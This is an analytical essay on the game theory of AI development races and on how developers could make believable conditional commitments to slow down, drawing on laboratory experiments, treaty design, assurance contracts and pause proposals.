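None of these experiments let players overtake each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked pairs of people to act as rival technology companies. In each round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it forward by 1.5. The other rules were as follows:

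- If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth onward, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average.
- The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units. In a tie, each got 50.
- A winner, or either player in a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability was a fixed maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. A loser faced no such risk.

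The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Each player could see the other's past choices, earnings, risk and progress. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and 340 of the 471 recruits completed the experiment. About 44% were South African. Each unit was worth two pence, so the prize was £2.

In any single round, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones. The only reason to choose Safe is the risk of a setback at the end. Suppose first that each player must keep the same choice in every round. The table gives the expected earnings over the whole race and the required confidence that follows from them, using the same letters as before.

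| Maximum risk | T: Unsafe against Safe | R: both Safe | P: both Unsafe | S: Safe against Unsafe | Game | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | None is enough |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 68% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 3% |

Always choosing Unsafe against a Safe rival earns 121.6 × (1 − maximum risk), which is less than the 59 earned by always choosing Safe once the maximum risk exceeds about 0.515. Against an Unsafe rival, it earns 68 × (1 − maximum risk), which is less than the 5.4 earned by always choosing Safe once the maximum risk exceeds about 0.921. When the maximum risk is below about 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose Unsafe. Between about 0.515 and 0.921, there are two equilibria, one where both choose Safe and one where both choose Unsafe. Above about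 0.921, the only equilibrium is for both to choose Safe.

These cutoffs don't hold if players can change course. Against a rival that always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that move carries a 10% chance of a setback, so a player who makes it earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

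The researchers therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these strategies available, always choosing Safe was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90% risk, the only equilibrium was for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other. In this game, a player who promises restraint unconditionally gives the rival a reason to choose Unsafe, but a conditional promise can hold if the risk is high enough. This result depends heavily on the rule that the player with even the smallest lead wins the whole prize.

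### What the players did

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. A player's willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

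Choices differed significantly between the 10% group and the other two, but the researchers added that group after seeing the first results. It was also 69% South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics, so it is weak evidence that greater danger made people more careful.

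The clearest influence was the rival's previous move. By the paper's main estimates, when the two companies were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds that the player would now choose Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe as if the rival had chosen Safe. If the player had just chosen Unsafe too, the odds were 2.7 times as high.

Part of this pattern may come from some pairs being more aggressive throughout. When the researchers accounted for each pair's typical level of risk-taking, the first figure fell to about 1.3 and was no longer significant at the 5% level. They warn that none of these estimates isolates the effect of one move on the next.

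The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. On average, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. But adding up the coefficients in the fullest model shows that the effect of a lead depended on what had happened in the previous round.

| Player's previous move | Rival's previous move | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step of lead |
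|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −7% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

After two Safe moves, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for a player one step behind than for a player who was level. This result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out the player's first move. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players with larger leads took more risks. This may be because people who like choosing Unsafe tend to get ahead, rather than because being ahead makes them reckless. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, so another team should repeat them before anyone relies on them.

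Players who were behind also had a selfish reason to choose Unsafe that might not exist in a real AI race. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player sure to lose could collect the higher earnings from Unsafe at no risk. A developer that expects an accident to destroy everyone would expect to be harmed even in second place.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players copy strategies that earn more. If players did this reliably, almost everyone would choose Unsafe at 10% and 60%, and almost nobody would at 90%. Participants' actual choices changed much less. The model fits them best when earnings have very little influence on which strategies spread, so it does little to explain why people chose as they did.

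### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game. The team included both researchers from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

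People differed from each other much more than copies of the same model did. Eleven typical patterns of play covered about 87% of the individual records, and the human players showed all eleven. Claude Opus 5's races all fell into two of them. That model chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so its choices changed with risk far more than people's did.

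Models are still poor substitutes for people in such experiments. Telling a model to play as a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks made almost no difference to their choices.

It is also unclear how well the models understand the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Its results show that a model can make a sensible-looking choice without understanding the game.

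Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily as the groups grew, but the payoffs changed with the number of players, so these figures do not isolate the effect of group size.

### From volunteers to companies and governments

The Zurich students earned about $21 each, and bonuses in the race experiment could not exceed £5. A company may lose billions by holding back, answers to investors, and has experts who can look for ways around an agreement. We should therefore not assume that half of AI developers will be conditional cooperators just because half of the students were.

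Even if the shares did carry over, they would matter less than who the developers are. If 30% of developers were free riders, a random group of five would have only a 17% chance of including none. But the leading developers are not a random sample, and their past conduct is probably better evidence about them than any laboratory average.

Results that depend on incentives should carry over to AI companies better than results that depend on kindness. Even a purely selfish company has reason to consider why a better-informed rival is delaying, or to worry that one of several competitors won't hold back. Higher stakes don't remove these reasons, though they may change how carefully a company weighs them. The fall in cooperation in large groups is also less of a concern if there are two leading developers than if there are ten.

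Players in the race experiment had more information than real developers do, since each could see exactly what the other had done and how much risk they had taken. They still chose Unsafe more than half the time. But they had no way to talk, make promises or agree on penalties. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing commitments and coordinated slowdowns next.

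## Promises that depend on what others do

In a prisoner's dilemma, a conditional commitment can remove both the fear of being left behind and the gain from racing while a rival holds back. In the earlier model of a race to superintelligence with a 5% chance of catastrophe, each side gets 0 if both hold back, −0.45 if both race, 0.5 if it races alone and −1.40 if it holds back alone. Suppose one side binds itself to hold back if, and only if, the other makes the same promise. The other side can then promise too and get 0, or refuse and get −0.45 at best. It can't get 0.5, because the first side won't hold back for a rival that is still free to race. No amount of trust was enough for joint restraint in that model, but two binding promises of this kind make joint restraint an equilibrium.

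### Promises that refer to each other

Each of these promises depends on the other, which looks circular. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed one way around the problem. Two players each submit a program that chooses for them and can compare its own text with the other program's. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. The texts match, so both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets no more than the payoff from joint defection.

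Matching texts is fragile because one extra space would make two programs different, and two companies' lawyers are unlikely to draft identical policies. More flexible ways of reading a rival's program can also fail. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, analyzing that code worked so badly that the top finishers ignored it.

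Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, let players commit using any device that fixes their choice in response to the other player's device. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive toward everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other spouse does, so both can hire one and settle peacefully.

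The flexible lawyer responds to the other side's choice of lawyer. If promises instead depend directly on each other's conduct, they may have no clear meaning. Two shops that each advertise a price $50 below the other's can't both keep their word. Two players who each promise to match the other's choice keep their promises whether they both cooperate or both defect. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by requiring every promise to specify an action for each promise the other side could make.

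Kalai and colleagues prove that, in any two-player game, a rich enough set of voluntary commitment devices can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what the other cannot stop them from getting. These outcomes include full cooperation, but also many worse ones. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that each player can submit a program that always takes the same action, which preserves the equilibria of the original game. Kalai and colleagues compare the players' problem to a real estate office full of different contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one, which they are unlikely to do without talking first.

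Developers also know things about their own models that their rivals don't. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theorem to players who have private information and can also make its disclosure conditional. For example, a developer could promise to share its test results with any rival that promises to do the same.

### Six developers and three thresholds

Suppose six developers each announce that they will delay training once another developer has started to delay. All six can keep that promise forever while continuing to train. For any delay to begin, either one developer must go first, or someone with the authority to do so must declare that the promises are compatible and that everyone starts on the same day.

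If a developer promises to slow down when "enough" rivals "verifiably" do so, the wording is too vague for anyone to prove that the condition has been met. A usable condition states which rivals count, what they must do, who checks and by what date.

The developers also have to decide how many of them must agree. Suppose a developer that delays loses 5, but its delay reduces the shared danger by an amount worth 2 to each of the six developers, including itself. A developer that delays alone loses a net 3. Two that delay together lose 1 each, three gain 1 each, and six gain 7 each. Whatever the others do, each developer is better off by 3 if it doesn't delay, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with six players.

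Each developer can sign a promise that it will delay if a set number of developers, including itself, sign. Suppose each has an independent 20% chance of being unable to sign, perhaps because its board or government forbids it. The table assumes that exactly the required number sign whenever that many can.

| Participation threshold | Gain to each signer | Gain to each developer outside | Total gain | Chance that enough can sign | Expected total gain |
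|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 7 | – | 42 | 26% | 11 |
| Four | 3 | 8 | 28 | 90% | 25 |
| Three | 1 | 6 | 21 | 98% | 21 |

With a threshold of six, no developer can free ride, but any developer can block the delay. With a threshold of four, the delay will probably happen, but the two developers outside gain more than the four inside. Every developer would therefore like to stay outside, and they may waste a lot of time settling which two do. A fifth developer has no reason to sign, because it gets 8 outside and would get 5 inside.

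On these figures, four is the best threshold. Six would be better if each developer were more than about 93% likely to be able to sign. If every developer that could sign did so, instead of leaving it to the others, thresholds of three and four would do almost equally well, with expected gains of 33 and 32. But at thresholds of three, four and six, nobody signing is also an equilibrium, since a single signature changes nothing.

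The example treats every developer's delay as equally useful. If most of the danger comes from the two most advanced developers, an agreement among the other four does little to reduce it, so the threshold should depend on who signs as well as how many.

### Why stable coalitions may be small

A threshold of six works only if the others would abandon the delay when one developer refuses. Suppose five have signed and the sixth refuses. The five would still gain 5 each by delaying without it, so they have reason to lower the threshold. If the sixth expects this, it will refuse, because it gets 10 by staying out and only 7 by joining. The fifth and fourth can reason the same way. Only when three are left would a refusal end the delay, because the remaining two would lose by continuing.

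In the 1990s, Scott Barrett, the economist who later ran the climate threshold experiments with Dannenberg, developed a theory of self-enforcing treaties on this basis, in which a coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, given how the remaining members would respond. The stable coalition in the example has three members, and would still have three if there were sixty developers.

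Barrett also concluded, more surprisingly, that a treaty can hold many members only when they gain little from it. Suppose each delay is worth 4 to every developer instead of 2. Two developers then gain by delaying together, so the stable coalition shrinks to two, although each developer would gain 19 if all six delayed. If each delay is worth only 0.9, members gain only if all six take part, so the stable coalition includes everyone, but each gains just 0.4.

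This is a serious concern for any conditional commitment that relies on a high threshold, because the signers will be tempted to relax the threshold exactly when a joint delay is most valuable. Barrett's argument loses its force if the signers can bind themselves not to relax it, or if staying outside puts non-signers at a serious disadvantage.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, would take effect at the start of 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organizations had ratified it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of those chemicals in 1986. Enough of them ratified in time. The treaty then required its members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, which gave those countries a financial reason to join.

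The example of the six developers shows how a threshold and a trade ban can work together. Suppose each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 1 and leaves the member's own payoff unchanged. With two members, a third developer still does better outside, where it gets 2 instead of 1. With three members, a fourth gets 3 whether or not it joins. With four, a fifth gets 4 outside and 5 inside, so it joins, and the sixth then does better inside too. A threshold of four would therefore bring the agreement into force just when the remaining developers begin to gain by joining. Among companies, such a boycott could raise problems under competition law.

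The Montreal Protocol's entry rule, unlike that of the nuclear test ban treaty, named no particular states, so one country's ratification could make up for another's absence. Large parties still had more power than small ones. Suppose an AI agreement needed two-thirds of the computing power of six developers with shares of 30%, 25%, 15%, 12%, 10% and 8%. If the largest refused, the other five would still have enough, with 70%, but any one of them could then keep the agreement from taking effect by also refusing.

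The ozone case was easier than AI in some ways. American government estimates at the time suggested that the United States would gain from cutting ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country did. Manufacturers were also developing substitutes for the chemicals, whereas an AI developer that delays its best model has no obvious substitute to sell. The parties later set up a fund to help poorer countries comply.

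### Refunds and bonuses

Economists have also looked for ways to start conditional agreements among private parties. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A resident who helps gains 900 if the others help too, but loses 100 if they don't. A resident who stays home while the others build gains 950.

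The mayor can deal with the fear of wasted effort by announcing that work will begin only if enough people turn up. The loss of 100 then becomes 0, but staying at home while the others work is still worth 950. If work will begin only if everyone turns up, the free rider also gets 0, and full participation becomes an equilibrium. In 1989, Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analyzed a version with money, in which contributors get a refund if the total falls short.

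A refund protects contributors, but it doesn't assure them that others will contribute. Someone who expects too few people to sign still has little reason to sign. Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract therefore adds a bonus, which the organizer promises to pay to everyone who signs if too few people do. When everyone's signature is necessary and the project is worth more to each signer than it costs them, signing is the better choice whatever the others do. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a donor who pays $80 toward something worth $100 to him. He gains $20 if the project succeeds and collects the bonus if it fails.

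Suppose a foundation offered this contract to the six developers, with a threshold of six and a bonus of 1. A developer that could sign would get 7 if all the others signed and 1 if they didn't, compared with nothing if it refused, so pessimism about the others would no longer stop anyone from signing. But if each developer had a 20% chance of being unable to sign, the agreement would fail 74% of the time, and the foundation would pay out about 3.2 on average. That could be a very large sum, since the bonus is a fifth of what a delay costs a developer.

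The contract has other limits. Tabarrok finds that if the threshold is below the total number of people, just enough sign to meet it and the rest free ride. If the project isn't worth its price to the signers, one fewer than the required number sign, so they can collect the bonus without paying for the project. The foundation would then be paying developers for a promise designed never to take effect. Success is also less certain when the organizer doesn't know how much people value the project. In one of Tabarrok's examples, the contract that earns the organizer the most succeeds only about half the time.

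Laboratory evidence is encouraging. According to Cato Unbound, Cason and Zubrickas found in 2017 that these contracts increased the provision of public goods. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok reports that the bonuses also worked in his own experiments, although as the inventor he is not a neutral judge.

### Letting each party name its own condition

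A single threshold has to suit everyone, and the organizer may not know where to set it. Under the binary conditional contribution mechanism, each participant instead says how many others must contribute before they will. The mechanism then selects the largest group in which every member's condition is met.

Suppose three people in a group of five will each contribute if two others do, the fourth requires four others, and the fifth refuses. The first three contribute. If all five require four others, everyone contributes. Those conditions would also be met if nobody contributed, so promises that merely match each other don't settle the outcome. The rule of choosing the largest group whose conditions are met solves this problem.

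*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) tested this with 195 people in groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, every player either kept 10 points or put them into a group project. Every point in the project usually paid each member 0.6 points, so players earned 30 points each if all contributed and 10 if none did. Some groups chose freely, and others used the conditional mechanism. In one version, each player had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the project, and only that player knew it.

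Groups using the mechanism contributed significantly more in both versions. The difference appeared mainly in the last ten rounds, as players learned to use it. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) reports that every stable outcome in the experiment fit its theory, which predicts that groups will settle only on outcomes where no change could make everyone better off.

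In the six-developer example, this theory rules out a stable group of three. Each of the three outsiders gets 6, but could safely offer to delay if all five others do. If all three made that offer, all six developers would delay and get 7 each. Groups of four and five could still be stable, because their outsiders get 8 and 10, respectively, which is more than the 7 they would get if all six delayed.

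The theory depends on repetition, because in a single round the mechanism has many equilibria, including one in which nobody contributes. It also depends on participants avoiding offers that could leave them worse off than they are now. In the experiment, a computer enforced every promise, and players had 20 chances to revise their offers. Developers racing toward a dangerous capability may not have time for that many rounds.

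*Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026), a very preliminary paper, extends the approach to contributions of different sizes and kinds. Each party makes two offers. The first protects the current agreement, and the second proposes something more ambitious. For example, a developer could offer a one-month delay if three others do the same, and a three-month delay if all five others do. If the second offer fails, the first still stands. With only one offer each, the parties could get stuck at a modest agreement, because anyone who asked for more would put it at risk.

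Under Oechssler's assumptions, the parties eventually reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else. Each party must be able to bind itself, for instance through national law, and must expect the others to repeat their latest offers. Oechssler calls this last assumption crucial and supports it with evidence from public goods experiments, but companies with lawyers and strategists may look further ahead. He cites experiments in which related mechanisms worked with groups of up to 15. He also helped organize a fundraiser for Ukraine that raised more than €60,000. Each person promised to give a certain number of euros if at least that many people promised the same amount or more.

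Parties can also simplify their conditions by negotiating over one number. In 2015, David MacKay, Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft argued that countries should negotiate a common carbon price, which each would accept provided the others did too. In the simplest version, each country names a price and the lowest applies to all.

The developers could choose the length of a delay by each naming one, with the shortest binding everyone. Suppose the costs and benefits in the example are for one month. If each developer instead set its own delay, one that cut its delay by a month would save 5 and lose only 2. Under the shortest-delay rule, naming a month less saves 5 but loses 12, because the other five also delay for a month less. No developer then gains by naming a shorter delay than it wants. A developer that wants no delay still has to be left out or paid to join.

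### Pausing when a test fails

In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme that combines a capability trigger with a promise between developers. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and deploying similar models, restricts access to those already released, and publishes no related research.
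3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator alerts the other developers, and they pause their own work on similar models.
4. The first developer secures the model against escape and theft, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

A developer that promises to pause alone has a reason not to look too hard for danger, because it would lose its lead if it found any. If its rivals have to pause too, it loses much less by reporting danger.

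But each developer then depends on everyone else's test results. If each of six developers independently had a 10% chance of failing a test in a given year, there would be a 47% chance of at least one joint pause that year. Alaga and Schuett therefore want a high danger threshold, but warn that it must not let dangerous models through. They don't say where to set it. They also don't say how alike two models must be to count as similar, so a rival that wants to keep training can easily argue that its model is different.

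Alaga and Schuett discuss four versions of the scheme. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, which is the easiest to start but the hardest to enforce. In the second, they sign a contract with penalties, although a developer could still pay the penalty and carry on. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, who tests their models, tells them when to pause and decides when they may resume. In the fourth, the law requires all this and a regulator supervises it.

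They find the common auditor particularly promising because it is useful and reasonably achievable. It solves the problem of vague conditions, since one organization applies the same tests to everyone and declares when a pause begins. Separate contracts with a third party might also avoid some of the competition-law problems of an agreement between rivals. If the developers used several auditors instead, a developer that was behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

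A common auditor does not solve the problem of getting developers to join. Alaga and Schuett expect that developers might join only if their main competitors do. The contracts could include their own participation threshold, so that none takes effect until, say, four of the six leading developers have signed. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is strong support for the principle, but the survey did not ask companies to commit to it.

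### A conditional walkout by researchers

Employees could slow AI development without their employers' agreement. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on LessWrong in May 2026, suggests a pledge for researchers at leading developers. If at least N employees at each company sign, each signer will "walk away" from their work on "AI model advancement" for at least K months. They could take leave, refuse to work on anything except safety, or walk out against company policy. The proposal leaves N and K open and suggests seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

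The plan starts with a survey to find out whether researchers would sign any version of the pledge. If enough would, a secure website would check that signers work at these companies and keep their names secret until the condition is met. It would publish the number of signers at each company without naming the company. Researchers could then see when a walkout was close and prepare for it.

Secrecy protects signers while the pledge is still gathering support, which is when they are most exposed. But the author can't check people's jobs without some risk of alerting their employers. Once the walkout begins, signers could lose their income or their jobs. A researcher on an H-1B work visa who loses a job in the United States has 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China may also face government scrutiny and punishments beyond losing their jobs.

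The pledge calls for a walkout only if enough staff sign at each of the seven companies, so the staff of any one company can block it. If thousands signed at six companies but too few signed at DeepSeek, nobody would walk out. Requiring enough signatures at only five companies would make a walkout much more likely, though the other two companies could use the walkout to catch up. The author asks whether the pledge would still be worthwhile without Chinese researchers.

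One commenter estimated that the less trustworthy developers were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI to take part. The commenter also worried that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that companies still need their researchers, but agreed that there may not be much time left for a walkout to have a major effect.

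The author argues that the pledge would be useful even if it never took effect, because signing shows a willingness to make a personal sacrifice. But if N is so high that nobody expects the walkout to happen, signers risk little, so signing is weak evidence of that willingness. A lower N would make each signature more informative, but would probably reduce the number of signatures.

Some researchers do want coordination. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," as Axios reported in July 2026. But signing a petition doesn't commit anyone to stop work, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many researchers would join a walkout. The proposed survey could include that question, with specific values of N and K.

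## What makes a promise believable

When a party announces that it will slow down, economists call the statement cheap talk, because it requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. Such talk may not be enough even in an assurance game, where each party wants to hold back once it expects the other to. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that in many of these games, a party that means to race also gains if its rival holds back. It would therefore make the same promise as an honest party, so the rival learns nothing from the promise.

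His objection applies to the earlier model of a race to superintelligence. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, each developer gets 0 if both hold back, −1.80 if both race, −1.00 if it races alone and −2.60 if it holds back alone. A developer that means to race gains 0.80 if a false promise persuades its rival to hold back. If the stakes are the same but the chance of catastrophe is q, the gain is 1 − q, so the developer has some incentive to mislead its rival unless catastrophe is certain.

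The same payoffs suggest a reply to Aumann. A developer that is sure its rival will believe its promise has no reason to lie, because it gets 0 by keeping the promise and −1.00 by breaking it. It does better to race only if it thinks the rival is less than 44% likely to hold back, which is the required confidence in this example. If it puts that chance at 30%, its expected payoff is −1.82 from holding back and −1.56 from racing. Racing would give it −1.80 if the rival were certain to race, so a developer that plans to race gains by falsely promising to hold back, even if the rival probably won't believe it.

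Whether a promise carries information therefore depends on what each side expects the other to believe. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would help anyway.

### Cheap talk in the laboratory

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, had pairs of people choose between a safe action, which paid 800 whatever the other player did, and a risky one, which paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. Without messages, no pairs reached the better outcome in the last 11 of 22 rounds. The rate was 53% when one player could announce an intention and 90% when both could. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, reports these figures but notes that the game doesn't test Aumann's objection. A player who takes the safe action earns 800 either way, so they have no reason to mislead the other.

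Charness changed the payoffs so that even a player who planned to play safe gained if the other cooperated. If both cooperated, each got 90, and if both played safe, each got 70. If only one cooperated, that player got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version, and the other got 80. To expect more from cooperating than from playing safe, a player had to be more than 67% sure that the other would cooperate in the first version, and more than 88% sure in the last. One player in each pair could send a written message about what they intended to do.

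| Game and order of events | Both players cooperate |
|---|---|
| Assurance game, no message | 16% |
| Assurance game, message before either player chooses | 86% |
| Assurance game, sender chooses before writing the message | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before either player chooses | 2% |

The 86% figure is strong evidence against the view that a rival should ignore any promise a liar would also make. But the payoffs mattered. In the prisoner's dilemma, 79% of messages promised cooperation, and only about one sender in ten kept that promise.

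Timing also seemed to matter, as Farrell had suggested. Cooperation was much less common when receivers knew that the sender had already chosen, and by the strictest statistical test it was then no more common than with no message. A developer may likewise convince its rivals more easily before it settles its plans for the next training run than after.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found much more support for Aumann. In their experiment in Manchester, both players sent messages at the same time. When a player who chose the safe action earned the same whatever the other did, messages raised the rate of the best outcome from 2% to 70%. When a player who chose the safe action earned more if the other cooperated, the rate rose only from 5.5% to 18.5%. Messages in that second game also raised the share of pairs choosing different actions, from 27%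 to 47%. Promises that only some people believe can therefore leave more people cooperating alone than no promises would.

The payoffs alone don't explain why the two experiments disagree. When Charness used the Manchester payoffs with a message from only one player, 84% of pairs reached the best outcome. *Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov, 2024) found a similar pattern, with a rate of 20% without messages, 90% with a message from one player and 51% with messages from both. Each version had only about 20 participants, but the results suggest that one clear announcement may work better than two simultaneous ones.

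Agranov also tested a version in which only one player gained from the better outcome, although the combined gain was the same. The rates fell to 2%, 27% and 28%. Players mostly acted on the messages they received, but senders proposed the better outcome less than half the time. Talk may therefore achieve little between a leader and a laggard if the leader would gain nothing from a joint slowdown.

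A more solemn promise can help. In *Coordination with communication under oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2018) invited people to sign an oath to tell the truth before they entered the laboratory. In the game that followed, a receiver could take a guaranteed 9.75 or rely on the sender, which paid 10 if the sender cooperated and 3 otherwise, so the receiver needed to be more than 96% sure of the sender. With the oath, players reached the best outcome nearly 50% more often, though they still missed it about 20% of the time. However, senders could only lose money by failing to cooperate, so the experiment doesn't show that an oath would restrain a company that could gain billions by breaking its promise.

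### Giving up the freedom to choose

A party that would gain by breaking its promise needs a way to make breaking it unattractive. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the way to do this is to give up some freedom of choice voluntarily, irreversibly and in full view of the other side. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more. With the lost bet, any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him, so once the seller knows about the bet, she can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

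Unlike Schelling's buyer, who commits himself to refusing a concession, a developer that promises restraint commits itself to giving something up. In an assurance game, an unconditional promise can persuade a rival to show restraint too, but in a prisoner's dilemma the developer should bind itself only to a conditional promise.

A penalty for breaking a promise can help even if it is too small to guarantee that the promise is kept. In the example with a 20% chance of catastrophe, a developer facing a rival that races loses 0.80 by holding back. A penalty above 0.80 would keep the developer to its promise whatever the rival did, but winning the race is worth only 1, so few companies would accept such a penalty. A penalty of 0.40 would still lower how confident the developer must be that its rival will hold back, from 44% to 22%. A rival that knew this would have less reason to fear that the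 developer would break its promise. *Compensating Commitments* notes that modern work on commitment gives particular attention to devices like this, which make an action less attractive without ruling it out.

Developers and states can use several devices.

| Device | What others observe | Who can check | How it can come undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost paid in advance | A canceled chip order or a model kept off the market | Suppliers, customers and auditors | The developer reorders chips or rents computing power |
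| Contract or law | The terms and the penalty | A court or regulator | The parties renegotiate, or the legislature amends the law |
| Outside party with power to block | Who holds the power, and on what conditions | The outside party, if it has access | The developer replaces, pressures or deceives it |
| Staged reciprocal steps | Each completed step | The other side, before its next step | Either side stops or cheats |
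| Reputation | The promise and later conduct | Anyone, if both are public | The developer reinterprets its promise or stops needing its reputation |

A sacrifice made in advance can back up a promise, just as a costly delay can back up a warning of danger. In the example, persuading the rival to hold back is worth 0.80 to a developer that means to race, but 2.60 to one that means to hold back. If making a believable promise required giving up 1 first, only the honest developer would do it. The sacrifice shows what the developer intends now, but it can't stop the developer from changing its mind. People may also draw conclusions from a decision not to make the sacrifice. In assurance-game experiments by the economist Andreas Blume and his co-authors, people sent far fewer messages when there was even a small charge for sending them, yet players could still reach the best outcome about as often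 as when messages were free.

A contract is weak if the party that would collect the penalty doesn't care whether the developer keeps its promise. Schelling's seller could find the person who had taken the bet and offer him a modest sum to cancel it. That person would have reason to accept, since he would get nothing if the house sold for $16,000. A developer that owed a charity $1 billion for resuming training could likewise offer it $100 million for a release. A release would be harder to buy if the developer owed the penalty to many separate parties, or to the rival, which would lose from the breach and so would want much more in return.

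A company can't cancel a law the way it might cancel a contract. Schelling observes that a government can negotiate more firmly when its legislature has fixed the government's position and won't meet again in time to change it. By the same logic, a safety law provides less assurance if the legislature can quickly repeal it. Schelling also suggests that democratic and totalitarian governments may differ in how far public opinion can bind them.

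A promise is more believable when an outside party can block the developer from breaking it, because the developer no longer controls the decision. Schelling mentions trucks with signs warning that the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock. Similarly, a company that rents out computing power could agree to start a large training run only if an independent auditor consented. An auditor who can only report a breach can inform rivals but can't stop the run. Either kind of auditor needs its own reason to be strict. Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

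### Small steps and reputation

Dividing a promise into steps limits how much either side can lose. Suppose each month a developer delays leaves it 5 points worse off and its rival 8 points better off. If two developers promise each other a year's delay and one secretly cheats from the start, the honest one could lose 60 points. If they instead promise one month at a time, and each checks on the other before renewing, the honest one loses only 5.

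While both sides keep their word, each gains 3 a month. A side that cheats gets 8 for one month and nothing after that, because the other side stops cooperating too. Keeping the agreement is therefore worthwhile if the arrangement has at least a 62.5% chance of continuing from each month to the next. If a breach stays hidden for d months, that chance must be at least (5/8)^(1/d), which is about 85% for three months and 92% for six.

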